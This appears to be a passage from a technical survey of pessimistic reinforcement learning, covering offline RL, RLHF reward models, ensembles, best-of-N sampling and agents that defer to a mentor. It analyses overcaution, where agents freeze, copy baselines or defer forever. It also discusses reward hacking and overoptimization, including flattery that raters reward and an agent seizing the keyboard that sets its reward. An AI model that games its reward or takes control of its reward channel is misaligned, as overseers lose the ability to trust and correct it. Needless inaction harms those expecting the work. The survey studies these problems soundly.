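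HiP3 has the highest averages in this comparison, but it needs the 100,000 further steps, and its performance drops at first when fine-tuning begins. For purely offline learning, the cautious methods in the comparison with NEUBAY still have the higher averages. HiP3 also uses trial runs on the new task to decide which policies to keep. Replacing those runs with estimates from the log lowered the average over four of the changed tasks only from 82.1 to 78.4. This change reduces the number of trials before fine-tuning, but the agent still has to practise in the real environment afterwards, which a designer who chose offline learning to protect patients may not be able to allow.

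## Rewards learned from human comparisons

The benchmark tasks discussed so far came with a reward function. When nobody can write one down, people can often say which of two outcomes they prefer, and an agent can learn a reward from their choices. The agent then has to learn both what people want and what its actions will do from limited data, so it is uncertain about both.

Most methods assume the *Bradley–Terry model*, in which every outcome has a reward r, and the probability that a person prefers outcome a to outcome b is

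P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b))))

If the rewards are equal, the person picks a and b equally often. If a's reward is one point higher, the person picks a with probability 73%, and if it is five points higher, 99.3%. Fitting a reward function means finding the one that makes the recorded choices most probable. If people chose a over b in 73 of 100 comparisons, the best fit gives a a reward 0.99 points higher than b's.

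Only the difference between the rewards appears in the formula. Adding 5 to every reward leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so no number of choices can determine this constant. An agent that maximizes reward doesn't need the constant, but worst-case planning depends on the zero point, so a pessimistic agent has to measure rewards against a reference.

The model fixes the unit of reward by defining one point as the lead at which people choose the better outcome 73% of the time. This makes the fit sensitive to careless raters. If they click at random in a tenth of the comparisons, a true lead of 5 points is estimated as 2.8 points, and collecting more choices from the same raters won't correct the error.

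### Why the best fit can fail

*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) proves that the reward that best fits the comparisons can produce a bad policy, however many comparisons there are. The proof uses four actions, which we can picture as an assistant's possible replies. Inventing a source lowers a reply's reward by 1 point, and including a summary raises it by 0.1.

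| Reply | Invented source | Summary | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | −0.9 |
| B | Yes | No | −1 |
| C | No | No | 0 |
| D | No | Yes | 0.1 |

All but one of the n comparisons are between A and B, and they give an accurate estimate of the reward for a summary. The remaining comparison, between B and C, is the only evidence about invented sources. The person has a 27% chance of picking B. In that case, the best fit gives invented sources a positive reward, and the agent invents them, which loses at least a point. Zhu and colleagues show that the expected regret stays above 0.1 for every n, because more comparisons of A with B contain no information about invented sources.

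Their pessimistic agent considers every set of weights close enough to the best fit, given the comparisons, and scores each reply by its worst case relative to a reference. If the reference is C, A and B score badly because the weight on invented sources could be far below zero. D differs from C only by its summary, whose value the agent can estimate from the comparisons of A with B. The agent picks D once it knows that value to within 0.1 points. Until then it picks C and loses 0.1 points. Its regret shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

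D doesn't appear in any comparison, but the data only have to cover the *difference* between D and the reference. This works because the reward is a weighted sum of known features. If a summary added more reward when paired with a true source than with an invented one, comparing A with B would be a poor guide to D.

### The worst case over rewards and transitions

*Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) extends the idea to tasks with many steps and to any class of reward functions, including neural networks. The data are N pairs of recorded runs, with the preferred run marked in each pair.

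The agent first finds the best-fitting reward. It then forms a set 𝓡 of all the reward functions in the class that fit the choices nearly as well, meaning that the log-probability of the choices is within a fixed slack of the best. Suppose people compared run X with a reference run 100 times and chose X 73 times. With a slack of 2, the set contains every reward that puts X between 0.56 and 1.46 points ahead. Suppose they compared run Z with the reference only once and chose Z. The best fit puts Z as far ahead as the class allows, but the set also contains rewards that put it 1.9 points behind.

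If the agent doesn't know the transitions, it treats them the same way. It fits transition probabilities to the recorded runs and keeps the set 𝓟 of all those that explain the runs nearly as well. Finally, it plans for the worst combination:

choose π to maximize: min over r in 𝓡 and P in 𝓟 of [J(π; r, P) − average of r over the reference runs]

Here J(π; r, P) is the return of policy π under reward r and transitions P. The agent prefers X to Z because X is at least 0.56 points better than the reference under every reward in the set. Zhan and colleagues recommend using recorded runs as the reference, such as the runs from one side of each pair.

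Their guarantee assumes that the true reward is in the class and that people choose according to a known formula such as Bradley–Terry. If the agent knows the transitions, its return is then, with high probability, below that of any target policy by at most a constant times

C κ √(log(M/δ) / N)

where M measures the size of the reward class and δ is the accepted risk of failure. The factor κ reflects how little a near-unanimous choice reveals. When one run is five points better, people nearly always choose it, and they would do the same if it were six points better. κ is about 5 if rewards differ by at most one point and 150 if they differ by up to five. The required N grows with κ², so the wider range needs about 875 times as many comparisons.

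C measures coverage. It is the largest ratio, over all rewards in the class, of a reward's average error about how far the target policy beats the reference to its typical error on the logged pairs. C is large if some reward fits the logged choices almost perfectly but is badly wrong about the target. If the target is the reference, C is zero, so the agent does at least as well as the reference.

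Unknown transitions add a second term, proportional to the number of steps, the largest possible total reward, and a separate measure of how well the log covers the target's steps. This term doesn't vanish when the target is the reference, so an agent that has to estimate the dynamics can end up performing worse than the behaviour it started from.

### When every step is covered but the run is not

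A log that covers each step the target policy takes is enough for learning transitions, but not for learning rewards from comparisons. Suppose a robot can take the corridor or the courtyard on its way out, and again on its way back. Every logged pair compares "corridor out, courtyard back" with "courtyard out, corridor back". People will choose each run half of the time if they like the corridor equally on both legs, and also if they dislike it equally on both. The log covers each leg by each route, but no number of these comparisons shows whether taking the corridor twice is the best plan or the worst. A log with a reward for each leg would show which.

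Zhan and colleagues prove that this difficulty is general. In some problems, the log covers every step of the best policy well, yet the regret of any method stays above a constant however many comparisons it has. In the worst case, what matters is how much more frequent *whole runs* are under the target policy than in the log. If the target takes each of 20 steps twice as often as the log does, its complete run can be about a million times as frequent. Restricting the class of rewards, for example to weighted sums of a few features, can greatly reduce the coverage required.

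The last step, planning for the worst case over both sets, is computationally hard in general. Zhan and colleagues suggest letting the adversary pick any reward, with a penalty for rewards that explain the human choices poorly, instead of restricting it to a set.

Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, give the two doubts separate penalties. Their agent has a fixed log without rewards and can ask people to compare runs. It scores a run by

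(estimated reward) − (disagreement among plausible rewards) − (disagreement among plausible transitions × largest total reward)

The loss splits in the same way when the agent asks people to compare runs from the log. The transition term shrinks as the number of logged steps grows, and the reward term shrinks as the number of comparisons grows. Collecting four times as many comparisons halves the reward term and leaves the transition term unchanged, so a designer can see which kind of data to pay for. The transition penalty has the same weakness as MOPO's, since it also penalizes uncertainty between equally good outcomes.

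Pace and colleagues also propose asking people about runs simulated in a learned model. Their agent is optimistic when choosing these questions, looking for runs that might be excellent, but pessimistic when choosing how to act.

### Two penalties in language-model training

Language models learn from comparisons through reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Developers first train a model to imitate good replies. They then train a second network, the *reward model*, to score replies based on people's choices between them, and finally train the language model to earn high scores. Zhu and colleagues treat the prompt as the state and the whole reply as one action. Even if each word is treated as a separate action, the dynamics are known, because the next state is just the text so far plus that word. The dynamics become uncertain when a model uses tools or holds a long conversation,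 but within a single reply only the reward is uncertain.

The standard safeguard is a penalty on distance from the original model, usually β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the new model always gives a reply that the original gave with probability p, the divergence is ln(1/p). With β at 0.1, the penalty is 0.69 points for always giving a one-in-a-thousand reply and 1.38 for a one-in-a-million reply. According to *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025), the penalty also limits how much the model can explore.

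Developers can instead train several reward models, called an *ensemble*, and penalize disagreement among them. They subtract a multiple of the spread of the models' scores, or use the lowest score. This penalty addresses uncertainty about the reward caused by having too few comparisons. A reply that the original model almost never wrote can go unpenalized if the comparisons clearly show that people like such replies.

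The distance penalty addresses coverage, using the original model's behaviour as a stand-in for the data. Like other penalties for departing from past behaviour, it doesn't shrink as the data grow. Neither penalty discourages flattery if the original model often flatters its users and the raters enjoy it, because flattery is then close to the original behaviour and every reward model scores it highly.

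### Reward models that share a mistake

An ensemble can only reveal errors on which its members differ. Suppose three reward models have errors with a standard deviation of 1 and a pairwise correlation of 0.9. The spread between the models is then only about 0.32, while their average score has an error of 0.97. Taking the lowest of the three scores subtracts about 0.27 points on average. If the errors were independent, it would subtract 0.85, and the error of the average would be 0.58. Adding more models with the same correlation can't reduce the error of the average below 0.95.

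High correlation between members is likely because they usually start from the same language model and learn from the same comparisons. If raters favour long answers, each random resample of their choices contains that preference. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reports that Gleave and Irving (2022) trained such an ensemble and found its disagreement only weakly related to its errors. Choosing new comparisons by disagreement worked no better than choosing them at random. They attributed the weak relation partly to the members' common starting point. But ensembles do help against errors that differ between members. In other experiments the paper reviews, combining scores cautiously substantially reduced overoptimization, especially when the comparisons were noisy.

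### Training one pessimistic reward model

*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (Xu, Kang and colleagues, 2025) instead makes a single reward model pessimistic. Its method, PET, repeatedly has a language model write 64 replies to a prompt and picks the one with the highest score. It then adjusts the reward model to score these picks lower relative to reference replies, while still fitting people's choices. This is close to taking the worst case over 𝓡, with a penalty in place of the set's limits.

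They tested PET on summarization with one-billion-parameter models. Each score is how often a larger language model preferred the new summaries to human-written ones, and the numbers in brackets are the divergence from the original model.

| Reward model | With KL penalty | Without KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% (9.2) | 7.2% (192.6) |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% (11.6) | 40.8% (114.0) |

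Training without any caution ruined the summaries. Either a pessimistic reward or a restraint keeping the policy near the original model was enough to prevent this, and the two worked almost equally well. Using both scored 4.8 percentage points lower than using the pessimistic reward alone, which is a direct measurement of overcaution. With the pessimistic reward alone, the policy moved very far from the original model and still wrote good summaries, so distance from that model was a poor guide to error here.

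PET had a clearer advantage in generating positive film reviews. It scored 98.3, against 91.8 for ordinary training with a KL penalty and 95.0 for the best of the other methods. The model that generated the preference labels also did the scoring, so Xu and colleagues could measure the true reward exactly, but they did not test the effect of mistaken labels. Their theory also assumes that the true reward is in the class of reward functions considered and that the choices follow the Bradley–Terry model.

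### Pessimistic selection among samples

Caution can also be applied after training. In *best-of-N* sampling, a model writes N replies and returns the one that the reward model scores highest. As N grows, the model is more likely to write a good reply, but also more likely to write a bad one that the reward model overrates. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) prove that on some problems the result eventually gets worse as N grows.

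Their remedy is to give each reply a weight, max(0, (score − λ)/β), with λ set so that the weights average one, and to draw a reply at random in proportion to its weight. A higher score raises the weight only linearly. If scores lie between 0 and 1 and β is 0.01, no reply becomes more than about 100 times as likely as it was under the original model. A reply that had a one-in-a-million chance under that model therefore has at most about a one-in-ten-thousand chance, even if it is mistakenly given the top score.

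This amounts to a distance penalty based on the chi-squared divergence, the same quantity that conservative Q-learning subtracts. The penalty for always giving the same reply is therefore about a thousand times larger if that reply is a thousand times rarer, whereas the KL penalty only doubled between one in a thousand and one in a million. Huang and colleagues note that a KL penalty can fail to achieve the best possible guarantee no matter how β is set.

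Up to constants, the regret of their method is at most

√(Cε²) + βC + ε²/β

where ε² is the reward model's average squared error on the original model's replies, and C is how well those replies cover a good policy, with 1 the best value. The term βC is the price of caution, and ε²/β is the price of trusting the scores. With ε at 0.01 and C at 16, the best β is 0.0025 and the bound is 0.12. If β is ten times too large, the bound is 0.44, and if it is ten times too small, the bound is also 0.44. The designer knows neither ε nor C, so β needs tuning.

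In the experiments, the small model Phi-3-Mini wrote up to 8,192 replies to each question. The table shows the percentage gain in accuracy over a single reply, for reward models from smallest to largest.

| Reward model | School maths: best-of-N | School maths: pessimistic | MMLU: best-of-N | MMLU: pessimistic | MATH: best-of-N | MATH: pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | −5.6 | 0.9 | −5.6 | −0.7 | 3.3 | 3.4 |
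| Gemma-RM | 4.1 | 5.6 | 7.6 | 14.3 | 15.4 | 18.4 |
| Llama-RM | 12.1 | 12.0 | 25.4 | 24.5 | 41.7 | 41.5 |
| Armo-RM | 13.1 | 12.4 | 16.2 | 21.1 | 21.7 | 26.7 |

MMLU here means its mathematics and chemistry questions, and MATH is a set of harder mathematics problems. Pessimism gained up to 6.7 points and never lost a full point. With OASST, the weakest reward model, it prevented most of the harm from best-of-N on two of the three tasks. With Llama-RM, best-of-N did little harm. Many of the differences are within the margin of error, which is about 4 to 6 points on MMLU and MATH. Huang and colleagues also report results with the best β for each case but kept N at its maximum for best-of-N. The losses from a badly chosen β would be larger.

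### Can caution before deployment backfire?

*Pessimism's Paradox* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) reports that a cautious start is an unsafe basis for further training. The researchers trained Qwen3-14B, a language model with 14 billion parameters, on recorded preferences with direct preference optimization, which fits a model to people's choices without a separate reward model. They used three values of a setting, β, that determined how closely the model stayed to its original behaviour: 0.31, 1.0 and 2.38. They then trained each version further on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, using the average score of three smaller reward models as the reward, and tracked the share of correct final answers.

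Sahoo and colleagues measure damage by the *Goodhart gap*, which is the reward models' score minus the true accuracy, after each is divided by its starting value. They add up the gap over training wherever it is positive. The totals rose with caution, from 31.1 to 43.0 to 145.8, and the researchers report a rank correlation of 1.0 between caution and the total.

With only three settings, that correlation is weak evidence. Three unrelated numbers fall into this order one time in six, so an exact test couldn't reach the usual 5% threshold, although the paper reports significance at that level. Sahoo and colleagues also derive a recommended β of about 1.08 by fitting a three-parameter curve to the three points. They acknowledge that such a curve fits perfectly by construction.

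The measure is a bigger problem. The gap was negative for most of the training, which by definition means accuracy had grown proportionally more than the score since the start of training. The paper interprets this the other way round. In the least cautious run, the gap reached about minus three million. The formula would give such a value if the measured accuracy started at zero and later rose to about 36%, because it would then divide by a tiny constant. The total includes only the stretches where the gap was positive. The paper doesn't give the accuracies, so readers can't check whether the cautious models became worse at mathematics.

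The proposed explanation also fits the data poorly. Sahoo and colleagues argue that caution makes replies less varied, which drives them into regions where the reward models are unreliable. But word choice was about equally varied at all three settings, and their derivation implies that variety should increase with β. The cautious models' replies were also closer to the reward models' training data, although disagreement among the reward models did rise, from 1.80 to 2.09. The later training used a distance penalty that also grew with β, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a cautious start from the effect of caution afterwards. And because the policy maximized the average score, with nothing subtracted for disagreement, the result isn't evidence against pessimistic ensembles.

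The worry behind the experiment remains reasonable, because a model that starts close to its original behaviour can still exploit a fixed reward model later. The outcome may be different if people keep judging what the agent does. Macuglia, Friedrich and Ramponi (2025), in *Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, study an agent that first imitates an expert and then learns from new comparisons of its own runs. The agent considers only policies within a certain distance of the imitated one, and that distance shrinks with more demonstrations.

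Macuglia and colleagues prove that keeping the agent close to the demonstrations reduces regret when it later learns from comparisons. Over 1,000 rounds of comparisons, the main term of their regret bound falls from about 49 with 100 demonstrations to about 10 with 10,000, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. In simulated control tasks, their agent also had lower regret than either imitation or learning from comparisons alone. The theorem assumes that the demonstrator is optimal, so staying close to the demonstrations can't exclude anything better. With a mediocre demonstrator, the same restriction could exclude improvements that the comparisons would have revealed.

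## When worst-case planning stops an agent from acting

Keeping an agent close to behaviour it already knows can make it safer, but too tight a restriction leaves the agent no choices. Each of the three forms of paralysis has its own drawback. A robot that does nothing receives no reward, and for a car on a motorway, stopping can itself be catastrophic. A robot that copies the policy that produced its logged data gets the same reward as that policy, so training it achieved nothing. A robot that defers every decision to a *mentor*, which can be a person or a trusted controller, gets the reward the mentor would get, but takes up all of the mentor's time.

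### Which form the extreme takes

Under objective pessimism, the form overcaution takes depends on the reference point. Maximin picks the reference policy if the set of candidate rewards is so wide that every other policy does worse than the reference under at least one of them. The robot then does nothing if the reference is to stay in the initial state, and copies the logged behavior if the reference is the policy that produced the log. If the reference is the mentor's policy, and the robot can follow it only by asking, the robot always defers to the mentor.

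Without a reference, the widest sets of candidate rewards produce a tie between policies. If every policy gets the lowest possible return under some candidate reward, all the worst cases are equal, and the robot's behaviour depends on how its program breaks ties.

Under coverage pessimism, the form inaction takes depends on how the penalty varies across policies. Buckman and colleagues point out that subtracting the same constant from every policy's estimate doesn't change which one the agent chooses. Only an uneven penalty can therefore push the agent towards a particular form of inaction. If the program also raises negative estimates to zero, as pessimistic value iteration does, a large enough constant makes every estimate zero and the agent again faces a tie.

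A large penalty for scarce data can make an agent do nothing useful, whereas a large penalty for departing from the behaviour policy makes it copy that policy. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes found an example of the first problem in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (2017). Their agent had to cross a five-by-five grid to the opposite corner, where it would receive one point. They trained several methods on each of 100,000 generated datasets. One method planned for the worst transitions and rewards within a margin of error around the logged averages. It ignored the goal and learned to stay in the middle of the grid, where the log had the most data and the margins were narrowest. The baseline policy had a return of 0.4, and the best policy 0.6.

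Another method subtracted a penalty for rarely logged actions. With a penalty of 0.004 or more, it behaved similarly. At 0.002 or less, it behaved like an agent without a penalty. At 0.003 it did very well on average, although some runs on small datasets were still catastrophic. A designer without a simulator would have little chance of finding such a narrow range.

### An agent that defers when the worst case is bad

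Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an idealized agent that defers when it is too pessimistic to act. It starts with a countable set of *world-models* that each predict the next observation and reward from everything that has happened so far. These models can describe worlds that change over time and events that have never occurred. Because each model predicts both observations and rewards, the agent is pessimistic about both. For example, two models might predict that a corridor leads to the same place but predict different rewards there.

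The agent uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each model. A number β, between 0 and 1, sets its pessimism. The agent takes the most probable models, in order, until their total probability exceeds β. Suppose five models have probabilities of 60%, 25%, 12%, 2% and 1%. If β is 0.8, the agent considers the top two, and if β is 0.95, the top three. It then plans for the worst of them:

choose π to maximize: min over the chosen models ν of V_ν(π)

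Here V_ν(π) is the discounted return that model ν predicts for policy π from now on, scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

At each step, the agent also decides whether to defer. It randomly draws one world-model and one model of the mentor, each according to its probability. It then compares X, the value of acting like that mentor in that world, with Y, the best worst-case value it can achieve by itself. It defers if X > Y + Z, where Z is a new random positive number at each step, so it defers more often when the mentor might do much better. If Z is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 2, and Y is 0.4, the agent defers 15% of the time when X is 0.7 but only 1% of the time when X is 0.42.

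The agent always defers when Y is zero. Every policy then has at least one chosen model that predicts no reward from now on, so every policy has a worst-case value of zero. Cohen and Hutter call this the *zero condition*. To stop it from recurring forever, they assume that every reward the agent receives exceeds some positive minimum, so a reward of zero represents something worse than anything the agent will experience. The rewards it receives then refute the models that predicted zero reward, and the zero condition occurs only finitely often.

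β has to be less than 1. With a rich enough set of world-models, there is always one that fits everything so far but predicts zero reward from the next step on. If β were 1, the agent would never discard such models, Y would always be zero, and the agent would defer for ever.

### What Cohen and Hutter prove

The theorems assume that the agent's world-models include the true world and that its mentor-models include the mentor's true policy. Under these assumptions, with probability 1, the agent's own policy is at least as valuable as the mentor's in the limit, and the probability that the agent defers to the mentor tends to zero.

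A further theorem is about events that have never happened, such as the flooding of a server room. Let E be such an event, and let μ_E be a world-model that matches the true world until E happens and predicts zero reward for ever afterwards. Until E happens, the two make identical predictions, so no observation can count against μ_E without also counting against the truth. If β is high enough to keep μ_E among the chosen models, causing E has a worst-case value of zero. The agent will then do something else or defer. The probability that it ever causes E for the first time without the mentor is at most

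(1 − β) / (prior probability of μ_E)

If that prior probability is one in a million, β must be at least 0.99999999 to keep the risk below 1%. The designers don't have to describe E or even think of it, but E must be computationally simple enough for the set to include μ_E. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act for a while first, which could greatly increase the agent's starting probability for the true world, and so for μ_E. They also prove that, under a similar condition on complexity, the probability that the agent ever does something the mentor would never do approaches 0 as β approaches 1.

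The theorem also applies to unavoidable events. For example, the start of the thousandth step has never happened before, and the agent can't prevent it. If β is high enough to cover this event, the agent must, with high probability, let the mentor take that step. The caution that protects against unknown disasters therefore also makes the agent defer when something new is harmless. This deferral fades because the models' prior probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so the priors of models for later steps eventually become too small to matter.

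None of this yields a practical agent. The calculations are feasible only for very simple sets of world-models, and the results describe what happens in the limit but not how long it takes to get there. Cohen and Hutter note that regret bounds are impossible in fully general environments because some actions lead into traps. The number of questions the agent asks may also grow without limit. For example, if the probability of deferring fell as 1/t, where t is the number of steps so far, the agent would ask about 7 questions in the first thousand steps and 14 in the first million.

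The comparison with the mentor also starts from the agent's current situation, so an agent that has already severely limited its own options only has to do as well as the mentor could from there. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, object that such comparisons can count an agent as successful after an irreparable mistake. The theorem on unprecedented events partly addresses this problem.

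Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent beats its mentor in one example, where the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action worth 1 point and another worth half a point. In the long run, the agent takes the better action more than half the time. They don't guarantee that the agent will beat its mentor in general. For more complex worlds, they argue informally that people often miss patterns that even a very pessimistic agent would be confident enough to use.

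The agent is also pessimistic only about the rewards it will *receive*. In the delivery robot example, it has received about 0.8 for each of 400 trips over soil that may contain seedlings. The likely world-models will all predict 0.8 for the next trip, whatever the designer would have wanted. Planning for the worst case helps only when the models predict different values for a reward that the agent has yet to receive. For example, the reward may be whatever number somebody types on a keyboard in one model, and how satisfied the operators are in another. Both models predict the same rewards until the agent takes control of the keyboard. If the agent considers both, it can't assign taking control a higher value than the second model predicts, which is presumably low. Cohen and Hutter offer this only as an informal argument.

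### Improving a baseline where the data allow

Where data are scarce, an agent can fall back on an existing policy, called the baseline, instead of asking for help. Laroche and colleagues propose a method for this called *safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping*, or SPIBB. The designer sets a minimum number of logged trials. For any action with fewer trials in a given state, the new policy keeps the baseline's probability. It gives the remaining probability to whichever of the other actions has the highest estimated value.

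Suppose the baseline takes actions A, B, C and D with probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, and only A and B have enough trials. If A looks better than B, the new policy takes A 70% of the time and keeps C at 20% and D at 10%. A variant can also lower the probability of rarely tried actions, but not raise it. If D looks worse than A, the variant moves D's 10% to A.

Laroche and colleagues prove that the main version's new policy is very probably at most slightly worse than the baseline. The theorem requires far more data than the method seems to need in practice. On the five-by-five grid, with γ at 0.95, a 5% risk of error and a largest possible return of 1, guaranteeing a loss of at most 0.1 takes a minimum of about 33 million trials per action. This calculation leaves out any improvement predicted from the log. In the experiments, minimums of 10 to 20 trials worked well. The variant has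 no such guarantee, but it usually did better, and even its worst 1% of runs stayed above the baseline. A 2019 successor, *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, reports that a softer version of the rule improved both safety and average performance.

How much this caution hurts performance depends on how good the baseline is. Laroche and colleagues tested baselines ranging from almost random to almost optimal in random environments with 50 states. With a poor baseline, an agent with no protection improved on it safely, while SPIBB was too conservative on small datasets but caught up on larger ones. With a very good baseline, only the SPIBB methods were safe in the worst 1% of runs. In a simulated helicopter task using a neural network, ordinary training produced a policy much worse than the baseline. SPIBB improved average performance with a minimum of one trial, but needed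 a minimum of eight to improve the worst tenth of runs.

### Measuring the worst case against a reference

*Relative pessimism* avoids a fixed minimum by looking for the policy with the best worst-case advantage over a reference. ATAC, which kept Hopper upright despite wrong rewards, works this way. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, set up a game between a policy and a critic, which picks a value function f. The policy's score is the average over logged states of

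f(s, the policy's action) − f(s, the logged action)

The critic f is trained to minimize this score plus w times its bootstrapping error on the log. A policy that copies the log scores zero for any f, and no policy's score exceeds its true advantage over the log, up to a scaling factor. The policy with the highest score is therefore at least as good as the one that produced the data. This holds for every w ≥ 0, given enough data, a critic that can represent the true value functions, and an exact solution to the game between policy and critic.

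When w is zero, the critic ignores the recorded rewards and transitions, and the agent comes close to copying the logged behavior. Raising w makes the agent use more of the recorded data. Cheng and colleagues suggest that a designer could start at zero and test gradually higher settings in the real environment, without expecting to do worse than the old policy. On one benchmark task, ATAC beat the old policy with w anywhere from 0.01 to 10, while a method based on the worst-case return instead of the advantage did so only within a narrow range. Tuning w still requires trials in the real environment, but they are less dangerous.

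ATAC's reference is the policy that produced the log, but a designer may want to improve on a different one, such as a hand-written controller. *Adversarial Model for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Bhardwaj, Xie and colleagues, 2023) introduces ARMOR, which allows any reference. ARMOR considers every model of the environment that fits the log nearly as well as the best one. It scores each policy by its smallest improvement over the reference across these models, then picks the policy with the highest score. By the never-worse-than-reference argument, this policy is at least as good as the reference if the set of models includes the true one and the agent can follow the reference. This holds even where the log contains no data.

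In an example from the ARMOR paper, an agent starts in the middle of a row of five cells and can earn 0.1 at the left end or 1 at the right end. The log shows only trips to the left, while the reference policy always goes right. An ordinary offline agent goes left because it has no data about the right. ARMOR goes right because some models that fit the log have a large reward at the right end, and under those models a policy that goes left does much worse than the reference.

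But relative pessimism cannot improve every reference. Xie, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2022), in *ARMOR*, prove that it gains nothing over a reference that is the best policy under even one of the remaining models. Under that model, every other policy has an advantage over the reference of zero or less, so no policy has a positive worst-case advantage. Relative pessimism also can't improve references chosen by maximin or minimax regret over the same models, or ARMOR's own output, so running the method again doesn't help. Xie and colleagues conclude that the reference defines what the agent is trying to achieve and is therefore more than a setting to tune.

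### Paying with questions

An agent that can ask a mentor doesn't have to give up return whenever it is unsure, but its questions take up the mentor's time. The number of questions it must ask depends on how widely each answer applies to other situations. In their 2024 paper on avoiding catastrophe, Plaut and colleagues assume *local generalization*: if the mentor considers an action right in one situation, taking it in a similar situation adds little risk. The extra risk is at most L times the distance between the two situations, where L is a constant.

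This assumption is not enough by itself. Suppose situations lie on a line of length 1, divided into 10,000 sections, and the safe action in one section reveals nothing about the next. The wrong action adds a risk of catastrophe that rises from zero at the edges of a section to 0.00005 in the middle. An agent that asks 1,000 questions over a million steps must guess in at least 9,000 sections. If it guesses wrong in half of them, its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about one in 77,000, although the mentor would have been safe. Plaut and colleagues prove that for any agent that asks questions on a share of steps that tends to zero, catastrophe becomes almost certain on some problems like this.

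They therefore also assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. Their agent predicts the mentor's action, then checks whether the mentor has already chosen that action in a situation within a set distance of the current one. If so, the agent acts; otherwise, it asks the mentor. It also occasionally asks at random to improve its predictions. The predictions keep mistakes rare, and the distance check limits the risk each mistake adds.

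Plaut and colleagues extended this in 2025 to agents that must also earn reward in worlds where some mistakes are permanent. Unlike Cohen and Hutter, they run the agent and the mentor separately from the same starting state, so an agent that wrecks itself at the first step has large regret. They prove that an agent with a small enough total risk of catastrophe also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor. If its extra risk over T steps is at most R on every problem that meets the assumptions, it earns at most (T + 1) × R less than the mentor.

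The table gives the bounds for T steps and situations described by n numbers, without constants or logarithmic factors.

| Result | Regret against the mentor | Number of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding catastrophe (2024) | T^(−1/(2n+1)) | T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) |
| Avoiding catastrophe (2025) | T^(−1/(2n+2)) | T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) |
| Earning reward (2025) | T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) | T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) |

In the first two rows, regret is the total extra risk, which tends to zero as T grows. In the last row, it is the total lost reward, which grows more slowly than T. If n is 1, the 2025 bound allows about 32,000 questions in a million steps, or 3%. If n is 10, it allows about 530,000, or 53%, and reaching 10% would take 10²² steps. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds are weak for large n and suggest that starting from a log could improve them considerably. Their agent also needs a perfect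 measure of distance, and they say reliably detecting unfamiliar situations is an open problem.

### A harmful baseline and an untried good action

Suppose a robot has three routes and a log of 100 trips made by an old controller. The controller took route A on 97 trips and damaged the floor, for an average reward of −0.9. It took route B on the other 3, for an average of 0.5. It never took route C, whose true reward is 1. As with the pot of gold in Lavaland, the robot has no data to distinguish route C from a disaster.

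| Remedy | What it gives up | Harmful baseline or mentor | Good action nobody has tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline bootstrapping | Gains from rarely logged actions | Keeps the harm until an alternative has enough trials | Never takes it |
| Relative pessimism | Gains that any remaining model contradicts | Keeps the harm until an alternative is better under every remaining model | Takes it only if the reference does |
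| Cohen and Hutter's agent | Mentor's time, and any practical algorithm | Can learn to do better if the harm lowers its reward | Avoids it until the mentor tries it |
| Plaut and colleagues' agent | Mentor's time | Copies the harm | Takes it only after the mentor does |

If SPIBB requires at least ten trips on a route, it keeps taking A 97% of the time, because only A has enough data. Once B has ten trips, SPIBB switches to B completely. Under relative pessimism, the switch also depends on how bad A is. Suppose rewards lie between −1 and 1, and each route has its own error margin, with an overall 5% risk of error. With A averaging −0.9, the agent switches to B after 9 trips on B averaging 0.5. If A had averaged −0.5, it would need 21 trips.

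ARMOR also lets the designer replace a harmful baseline with a reference known to be harmless, even one that isn't in the log. The designer has to choose that reference well. If the right-hand end of the five-cell row were a staircase instead of a reward, the log would be the same, and ARMOR would still follow its reference to the right.

A harmful mentor is a more serious problem for Plaut and colleagues' agent, which learns only from the mentor's actions and never from rewards. If the mentor damages the floor on every trip, the agent can do the same and have no regret. In their 2024 paper, Plaut and colleagues suggest that if no mentor is almost always safe, it may be better to avoid the application altogether. Cohen and Hutter's agent does learn from rewards, but its protection against unprecedented events doesn't cover the mentor's actions, and once the mentor has caused a kind of damage,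 that damage is no longer unprecedented.

None of the four remedies leads the agent to take route C unless a person or another policy takes it first. A mentor who sometimes experiments can help. Plaut and colleagues describe a result by Kosoy (2019) showing that, in problems with finitely many states and hypotheses, the agent can eventually earn nearly the best possible reward if the mentor takes only safe actions and sometimes takes the best one. An adaptive policy could try C on its own, but this is sensible only if a bad trip does little harm.
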